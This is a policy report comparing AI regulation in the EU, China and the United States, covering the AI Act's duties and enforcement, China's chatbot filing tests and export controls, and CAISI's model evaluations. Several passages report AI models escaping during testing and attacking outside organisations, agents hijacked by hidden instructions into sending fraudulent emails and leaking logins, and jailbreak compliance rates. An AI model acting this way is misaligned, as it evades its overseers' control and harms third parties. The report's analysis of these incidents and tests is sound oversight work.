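The company first has to classify its product. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, with an exemption for tools that only do a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common layout. The exemption never applies to software that profiles people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, as a ranking program does. American agencies can argue that the software is not high-impact because a human recruiter makes the decision, but this argument would fail in the EU.

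Next the company has to manage the risks and examine its data. If it trained the program on an employer's past decisions, the program may have learned that employer's preferences. In a test with 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, it might shortlist 300 men and 210 women. The company must look for such a gap and take appropriate measures against it. The Act does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, so the company needs technical standards to determine how to test for one and discrimination law to determine how large it may be.

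The company then writes technical documentation covering the design, data, test results and arrangements for human oversight, and keeps it for ten years. The program must also log its operation so that someone can later reconstruct what it did.

A company that makes hiring tools carries out its own conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. It compares its product with the requirements, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and enters the product in the EU database. No official has to see the program before it goes on sale, though some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The procedure for hiring software is closer to the way American carmakers certify their own cars than to the FDA's review of medical devices. As with the FDA's change control plans, the company can make a later change without a new assessment if it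 described that change in the first one.

The employer must assign a trained person to oversee the program, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using AI to help decide about them. A rejected applicant can ask what part the program played. A public employer must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the program. The Commission published a draft form for this assessment in November 2026 and asked for comments by 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A private employer hiring for an ordinary business does not have to fill it in.

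After the sale, a national authority supervises the product. It can demand the documents, test the program, order the company to correct or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide sales. The company must report serious incidents, including breaches of discrimination law. But applicants who are not shortlisted rarely know why, so an authority that waits for complaints will probably hear of few problems.

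None of these duties applies before 2 December 2027. Even then, a private employer can keep using a program that was already on the market until its maker significantly changes the design, and a maker may well argue that routine retraining is not a significant change.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Several US proposals use a threshold ten times as high.

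Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute. One is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which brings the total to six:

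C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The developers of these models have published both figures:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion in use | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
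| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 shows why training compute is a weak measure of a model's abilities. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so only those count towards its compute. When it came out, it did about as well on many tests as the largest Llama model, with less than a tenth of the compute. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is harmless.

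The threshold is also getting cheaper to cross. A well-run project got roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million. By the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. Still, a compute threshold has the advantage that a developer can calculate compute before training starts, when nobody can test the model for dangerous abilities. A developer that expects to cross the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission.

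### Duties and the code of practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The developer must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless it is a smaller open-source model. If the model is above the threshold, the developer must also test it (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

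These duties are vague, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which appeared in July 2025. A company that follows the code's safety chapter decides beforehand how much risk it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. It has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must prove compliance another way.

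Signing gives companies limited protection. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, only a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has formally recognised, creates a legal presumption that a product complies. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI. If OpenAI offers a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office checks whether the chatbot tells people that it is AI. If a Spanish company builds a chatbot on the same model, a Spanish authority checks the chatbot and the AI Office checks only the model. The AI Office also covers AI built into the largest online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act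 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A separate supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the date. A year later the Commission was still reminding governments to designate authorities properly and give them enough resources. The Commission itself announced the post of lead scientific adviser to the AI Office in May 2024 but filled it only in the summer of 2026, with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The scientific panel, 60 outside experts who can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, dates only from 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), two months before enforcement began.

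Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in a written answer that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The Commission then announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). If all of them work on frontier models, the EU will have about 75 to 80 people for this, still fewer than the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Unlike the British testers, the EU's officials also have to build cases that can survive in court. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks want 160 staff by 2030,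 and expects enforcement to depend on complaints until then.

The standards are even later. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the European Parliament briefing describes the rest as still under development. The maker of the hiring tool would need the standards in order to know what counts as an adequate test for bias.

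### The digital omnibus

The missing standards were a main reason for changing the timetable. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Under this proposal, the high-risk rules would have started to apply once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so the rules will now apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, it came into force on 27 July, six days before companies would have had to comply under the old timetable.

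| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those developers; labels for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; machine-readable marks on the output of generators that were already on the market in August |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a "sandbox", where companies can try out AI under supervision |
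| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The omnibus also extended the law by banning AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, a subject that the Grok affair had made urgent in January. But *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators moved AI in machines largely from the AI Act to the existing machinery law, because applying both laws together might have led to overlaps. This is a small win for those who think sector regulators should handle AI.

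### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

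The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it received its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could in extreme cases recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

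Those incidents were the break-in at Hugging Face and a second escape, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed since, Uuk reports. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

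Any case over the escapes will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because both escapes happened during tests. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can punish them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission can argue that the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, which its 2025 guidelines date from the start of the main training run. This argument is much stronger for a model that later went on sale in the EU than for one that was never released. If the Commission loses, it will be unable to regulate models in internal testing, as Tutt's agency would have been.

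By early December the Commission had asked questions but had announced no fine, order or recall. That pace is reasonable for a power only four months old, and the requests obtained, without further action, answers that Britain had no legal power to demand. Legal powers have not guaranteed early access, however. The EU waited months to see Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), though its power to demand access dates only from August.

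### Burden and delay

European companies have complained about the Act since before it passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped the debate, also wanted to postpone the high-risk rules.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to check for conformity, or 5 to 9 per cent of its value in total. But a supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The complaint is most convincing for small companies, because a large supplier can spread this cost over hundreds of sales, while the maker of a single hiring tool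 may not earn it back for years. *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, notes that the omnibus simplifies some of small companies' obligations.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus makes mostly cosmetic changes, which only give Brussels more time. The criticism is largely fair, because a company that finds the requirements too heavy in 2026 will face nearly the same ones in 2027. Companies that prepared for the original date have also spent money earlier than their rivals had to.

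By contrast, The Future Society and other campaign groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, asking them to enforce the frontier rules fully and to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where requests for information are not enough. They also wanted officials who can check developers' claims about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies themselves declare. The Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

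The two complaints mostly concern different parts of the Act. Companies object mainly to the high-risk rules, and delaying those is defensible because, without standards, each company would have had to guess what an adequate bias test was, and each of 27 countries might have judged the guess differently. But people who apply for jobs, loans or university places will wait at least another 16 months for protections that the legislators thought they needed in 2024. Nobody can say how many of them a faulty program will reject in that time, because the omnibus also postponed the database and incident reports that might show it.

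The compliance burden is a much weaker objection to the rules for frontier models. These rules fall on a few dozen developers, most of which had promised to do similar things voluntarily, and a safety report costs little compared with a training run. The limit on the protection these rules offer is the AI Office's capacity to check the reports it receives. Hiring another 80 evaluators would cost the EU perhaps €10 million to €15 million a year, less than the fine it could impose for one serious breach.

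## China: a national plan, registration and security reviews

China has written separate rules for one kind of online service after another, whereas the EU sorts AI into risk classes under a single law. Since August 2023, companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have had to assess its safety and file it with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an office of the Communist Party. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings for generative AI services, according to the regulator's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The tests required for a filing cover terrorism and discrimination, as well as content that harms the national image. Although outsiders know a good deal about the procedure, they know very little about how much harm it prevents.

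### The targets of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, nine months after the White House report. It is mainly an industrial plan. The core AI industry was to reach 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, by which time China should be "the world's primary AI innovation center", in the English of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Each stage also has a target for law and ethics:

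| Year | Target | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" | Eight principles from a government expert committee; a duty to label deepfakes in online audio and video |
| 2025 | First system of laws, regulations and ethical norms; the ability to assess and control AI security | Binding rules on four kinds of online AI; a filing system; a national technical standard; no general AI law |
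| 2030 | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms | Not yet due |

China has met the first two targets on a generous reading, which is easy to give because they require only an "initial" system. But the rules differ somewhat from what the State Council planned. It wanted legislation to start with driverless cars and service robots, along with research on who bears civil and criminal responsibility when AI causes harm. The first major national rules covered news feeds instead, while the city of Shenzhen wrote its own law on driverless cars in 2022. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025.

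On safety, the plan called for early warnings of security problems, a shared platform for testing AI products, and supervision of how algorithms are designed and used. It also set up an implementation office in the science ministry and required annual assessments of progress, which the American recommendations of 2016 lacked. The State Council also hoped that AI would help maintain social stability by tracking "group cognition and psychological changes". Both aims, controlling AI and using it for social control, reappear in the later rules.

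China's priorities have stayed largely economic. The State Council's later opinion on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative names science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance and global cooperation as the key areas, and includes security and controllability among its general principles.

### From news feeds to labels

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They let users switch off personalised recommendations, forbid shops from using a customer's profile to charge unreasonably different prices, and require delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest when software assigns the orders. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch. This requirement created the registry that later included chatbots.

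The rules on synthetic media took effect on 10 January 2023. A company that offers tools for making deepfakes must verify its users' identities, label output that could mislead the public, and remind users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. Officials had issued the rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the definition of synthetic media already included software that answers questions in text.

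Chinese regulators still wrote a third set of rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The April draft required training data to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could have guaranteed. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. The filing system therefore doesn't cover a model in internal testing, and it wouldn't cover a Chinese equivalent of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

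Since 1 September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The label must be visible or audible where people might be misled, and every generated file must carry a hidden label in its metadata. Social networks must check uploads for the hidden label and warn users when they find it or suspect that AI made the content.

### One chatbot goes through the process

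In China, a company that has trained its own language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public needs a full filing, which begins with a self-assessment. If it builds the chatbot on another company's filed model instead, it only has to register with the local internet office.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out the method. The standard is formally voluntary, but it was written to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably not succeed in filing.

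The assessment starts with the training data. The company samples a website's content before copying it, and may not use the site if more than 5 per cent is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples the data again after collecting it. Later its staff check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and 96 per cent must be acceptable. Data from abroad must be in a "reasonable" proportion to Chinese data, though the standard gives no figure.

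Next the company writes its own test questions and puts them to the model:

| Test | Minimum number of questions written | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

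The questions the chatbot should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. The company therefore can't pass by making it refuse to discuss politics, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

The company sends its self-assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial internet office. Officials there and in Beijing then test the chatbot. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that many of their questions concerned political topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and took months of guessing and adjusting to pass.

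Once it has approval, the company must display the model's name and filing number in the product. It updates its list of at least 10,000 keywords every week and its test questions every month, suspends users who keep entering prohibited material, and repeats its own assessment after important updates. Under the 2023 rules, officials who inspect the service can require the company to explain where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose permission to operate the service.

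### Thirty-one risks and one score

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for the stability of the political system. The standard's list of risks mixes all of these:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health | 450 |
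| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 100 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 140 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Gross scientific errors in medical advice | 40 |

Some items are purely political, such as harming the national image. Others, such as privacy and medical errors, would be familiar to British or EU regulators. A few, such as "false and harmful information", can serve either purpose. Officials could use that item to object to a chatbot that invents a cure for cancer, or to one that describes the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989.

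The tests combine all 31 risks in one score, so a chatbot can do very badly on one of them and still pass. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that answers all 25 with terrorist propaganda and makes no other mistake scores 97.5 per cent. It could also pass the refusal test. If 20 of that test's 500 questions are about terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12, and a chatbot that answers those 12 but refuses the rest scores 96 per cent.

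By the same arithmetic, a chatbot could fail every question on inciting subversion and still meet the published pass marks, but the Cyberspace Administration would be very unlikely to approve it. The agency's own tests on political subjects are therefore almost certainly stricter than the published pass marks. Outsiders cannot tell whether its tests on terrorism or medical advice are also stricter.

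None of the 31 risks explicitly covers an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or escaping human control. Officials could stretch "endangering national security" to cover the first two. Still, companies that have filters and testers to catch political content can also use them to catch bomb-making instructions, so political censorship has probably led companies to acquire some of the tools and staff that safety work needs.

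### Filings and enforcement

The number of filings is growing steadily, and the number of simpler registrations much faster. The earliest totals here come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a report in a Chinese business outlet:

| 2026 | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
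| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

At the latest rate, the national office completes about three filings a working day. That would be fast if each filing involved thorough tests of a new model, but provincial offices do part of the work and many of the filed services are narrow. The totals include only successful applicants. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice doesn't give test scores or the number of refusals, so readers can't calculate the refusal rate from it.

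Enforcement after launch is easier to see. The Cyberspace Administration said that in the first phase of a spring 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. The campaign's targets included services without a filing and apps that undress people in photographs. In 2024, local offices in Chongqing had punished small websites for skipping the security assessment or letting chatbots produce prohibited content.

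These are the regulator's own figures and they combine very different offences, but they do show that the filing duty has consequences, mostly for small services.

### The Safety Governance Framework and the Cybersecurity Law

Chinese officials do write about the dangers that the standard leaves out. In September 2024 TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and possible countermeasures. The risks include AI that helps with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people. A second version, in September 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control and more material on models that anyone can download.

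The framework is advisory, like the NIST framework in the United States, and includes no pass-or-fail test. Companies in China face a detailed procedure with numerical criteria for chatbots that insult national heroes, but have only general guidance for chatbots that could help someone make a virus. Research institutes do some of the testing that the framework lacks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published evaluations of frontier risks in 2025, but companies don't need to pass them to get a filing number.

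The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brings AI safety into statute. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but gives developers no specific new duty. The changes to penalties matter more in practice, because the generative AI rules rely on other laws for most of their punishments. The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which a company can face for failing to stop prohibited content if the consequences are particularly serious.

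### Quick rules and hidden results

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2023 that each narrow rule on AI gave Chinese regulators experience and tools they could use in the next. The registry for news feeds became the model for chatbot filings, and the requirement to label deepfakes grew to cover nearly all AI-generated content.

The technical standard developed in the same way. TC260 published a draft in October 2023, two months after the generative AI rules took effect, and issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) the following February. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes the 31 risks and the 5 per cent limit on bad data, both of which the national standard kept. TC260 worked much faster than Europe's standards bodies, partly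 because it had a narrower task. It also drew on the knowledge of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which helped to draft the standard alongside a research institute of the police ministry.

This approach reduces the harm from mistakes, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for companion chatbots, including a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a requirement that a human take over if a user talks of suicide. One of the services filed in September and October 2026 offered human-like interaction.

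The other view is that nobody outside the system can check whether any of this makes AI safer. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Companies write their own test questions and have an incentive to write easy ones. Officials keep their own tests secret, which stops companies from training for them, but this doesn't justify keeping the results secret too. The Cyberspace Administration could publish average scores for each group of risks without revealing the questions.

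In January 2025 researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to get DeepSeek's R1 model to comply with 50 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and it blocked none. DeepSeek already had a filing for its chatbot. But a filed service has keyword filters around the model, the national standard was not yet in force, and Meta's largest Llama model, which no Chinese official had approved, failed 96 per cent of the time. The result suggests that a filing did not guarantee resistance to misuse, but it is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek would have done worse without one.

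Sheehan's argument is convincing for online content, where the regulator has years of practice and knows what it wants to prevent. It is much weaker for weapons and loss of control, because Chinese regulators have hardly used binding rules there and so have had less chance to learn.

### Export controls on 23 AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. China has used the catalogue as a tool of trade policy before. According to Clifford Chance's *The legal landscape for artificial intelligence in mainland China*, the commerce ministry added personalised recommendation technology in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an executive order. That order targeted TikTok's owner, and the addition gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app's algorithm.

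This time the ministry gave safety as its first reason. According to Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), it proposes to ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and to require a licence for technology that helps to find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, agents that serve defence or core government work, and some advanced chip designs. The same draft protects 12 solar technologies and five in biomedicine, so preventing dangerous AI from spreading is not its only purpose.

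What counts as an export depends on how a foreign customer gets the model:

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted AI technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | No control |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Installs it in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence where risks are fairly low |
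| Releases it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | No control |

The distinction protects Chinese companies' foreign sales, but it is only partly sensible as a way to prevent misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for hackers and cut them off, which justifies lighter treatment of websites and apps. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, so publication is the riskiest way to release a model that is good at hacking. Yet for restricted technology, the ministry proposes to approve publication almost as soon as a company applies. A total ban would apply only to prohibited technologies, and a general-purpose model that writes both ordinary software and malicious code is hard to classify as either restricted or prohibited.

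Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had worried the government and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. In September China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

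Public comments on the proposal closed on 15 November. Until the new catalogue takes effect, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires companies to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of them. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account linked to state television. Companies mainly have to state the parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. These details help officials follow the trade in AI, but officials would need a model's test results to judge whether it was safe to publish.

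## US government testing of frontier models

The US federal government tests a frontier model only if the developer agrees, whereas in China a company can't open a new chatbot to the public until officials have dealt with its filing. Since 2023 a small centre in the Commerce Department, which has had three names, has done most of the publicly known US testing. President Biden also ordered developers to report on their largest models, but President Trump revoked the order. In June 2026 Trump invited developers to give the government early access to models that are good at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects secret networks, decides which models qualify. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it.

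### The reporting duty of 2023

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit, and placed it in NIST, which writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. Two days earlier, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which mostly assigned tasks to agencies. He based the one part that applied to private companies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

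A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. The company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the work and the finished weights from theft, and what its red teams had found when they tried to make the model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in less than 12 days, or in about a month at the 40 per cent efficiency of a well-run project.

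The duty gave the government information but no power to block a release. A company could have reported that its model helped amateurs make a pathogen and still released the model the next day. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Few models released by then, if any, had reached the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, so the duty ended just before it would have had much effect.

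### Agreements with developers

The institute gained access to models through agreements it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, not through that duty. The agreements let it examine major new models before and after their release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both institutes published the results.

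In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its main tasks became making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for threats to national security such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and evaluating foreign models. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests, since its earlier tests of Claude and o1 had already concentrated on hacking and biology.

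CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST also lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. Under it, CAISI helps evaluate AI that federal agencies are about to buy. This is a sensible use of a central team, because many agencies have no one who can judge a vendor's test results.

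### How the centre measures a model

An evaluation at CAISI, like many of the British institute's tests, starts with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks that software can mark. The evaluators run each model on the same tasks and compare how many each one completes.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, on nine benchmarks in five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), according to the text reproduced in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*. If a benchmark's tasks were in a model's training data, a high score may show only memorization, so CAISI included two benchmarks whose tasks it believed no model had seen. One was a set of abstract puzzles that its makers keep mostly private, and the other was PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built.

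Small benchmarks also give imprecise scores. In a preliminary comparison of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, CAISI based the model's hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A model that solves 20 of 41 tasks has a success rate of 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 34 to 64 per cent. CAISI said its estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than its estimates for other models.

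To combine benchmarks of different difficulty, CAISI places all models on one scale, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. For two models that are *d* points apart,

odds of the better model ÷ odds of the weaker model = 10^(*d*/400)

Each 400 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points above it solves 91 per cent, and a model 800 points above it solves 99 per cent. The rise from 91 to 99 per cent therefore counts as much as the rise from 50 to 91, though it looks much smaller as a percentage.

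CAISI then plots the leading American models by release date and draws a trend line through their scores. DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind this trend. It cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

Of CAISI's published evaluations, the one from autumn 2025 is probably the most informative about safety, because it tested how easily outsiders could misuse a model as well as how capable the model was. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the revised R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

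One security test measured how easily software agents could be hijacked. The evaluators gave an agent an ordinary job, such as dealing with a user's email, and hid an attacker's instructions in the material it had to read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on login details.

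In another test, which used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

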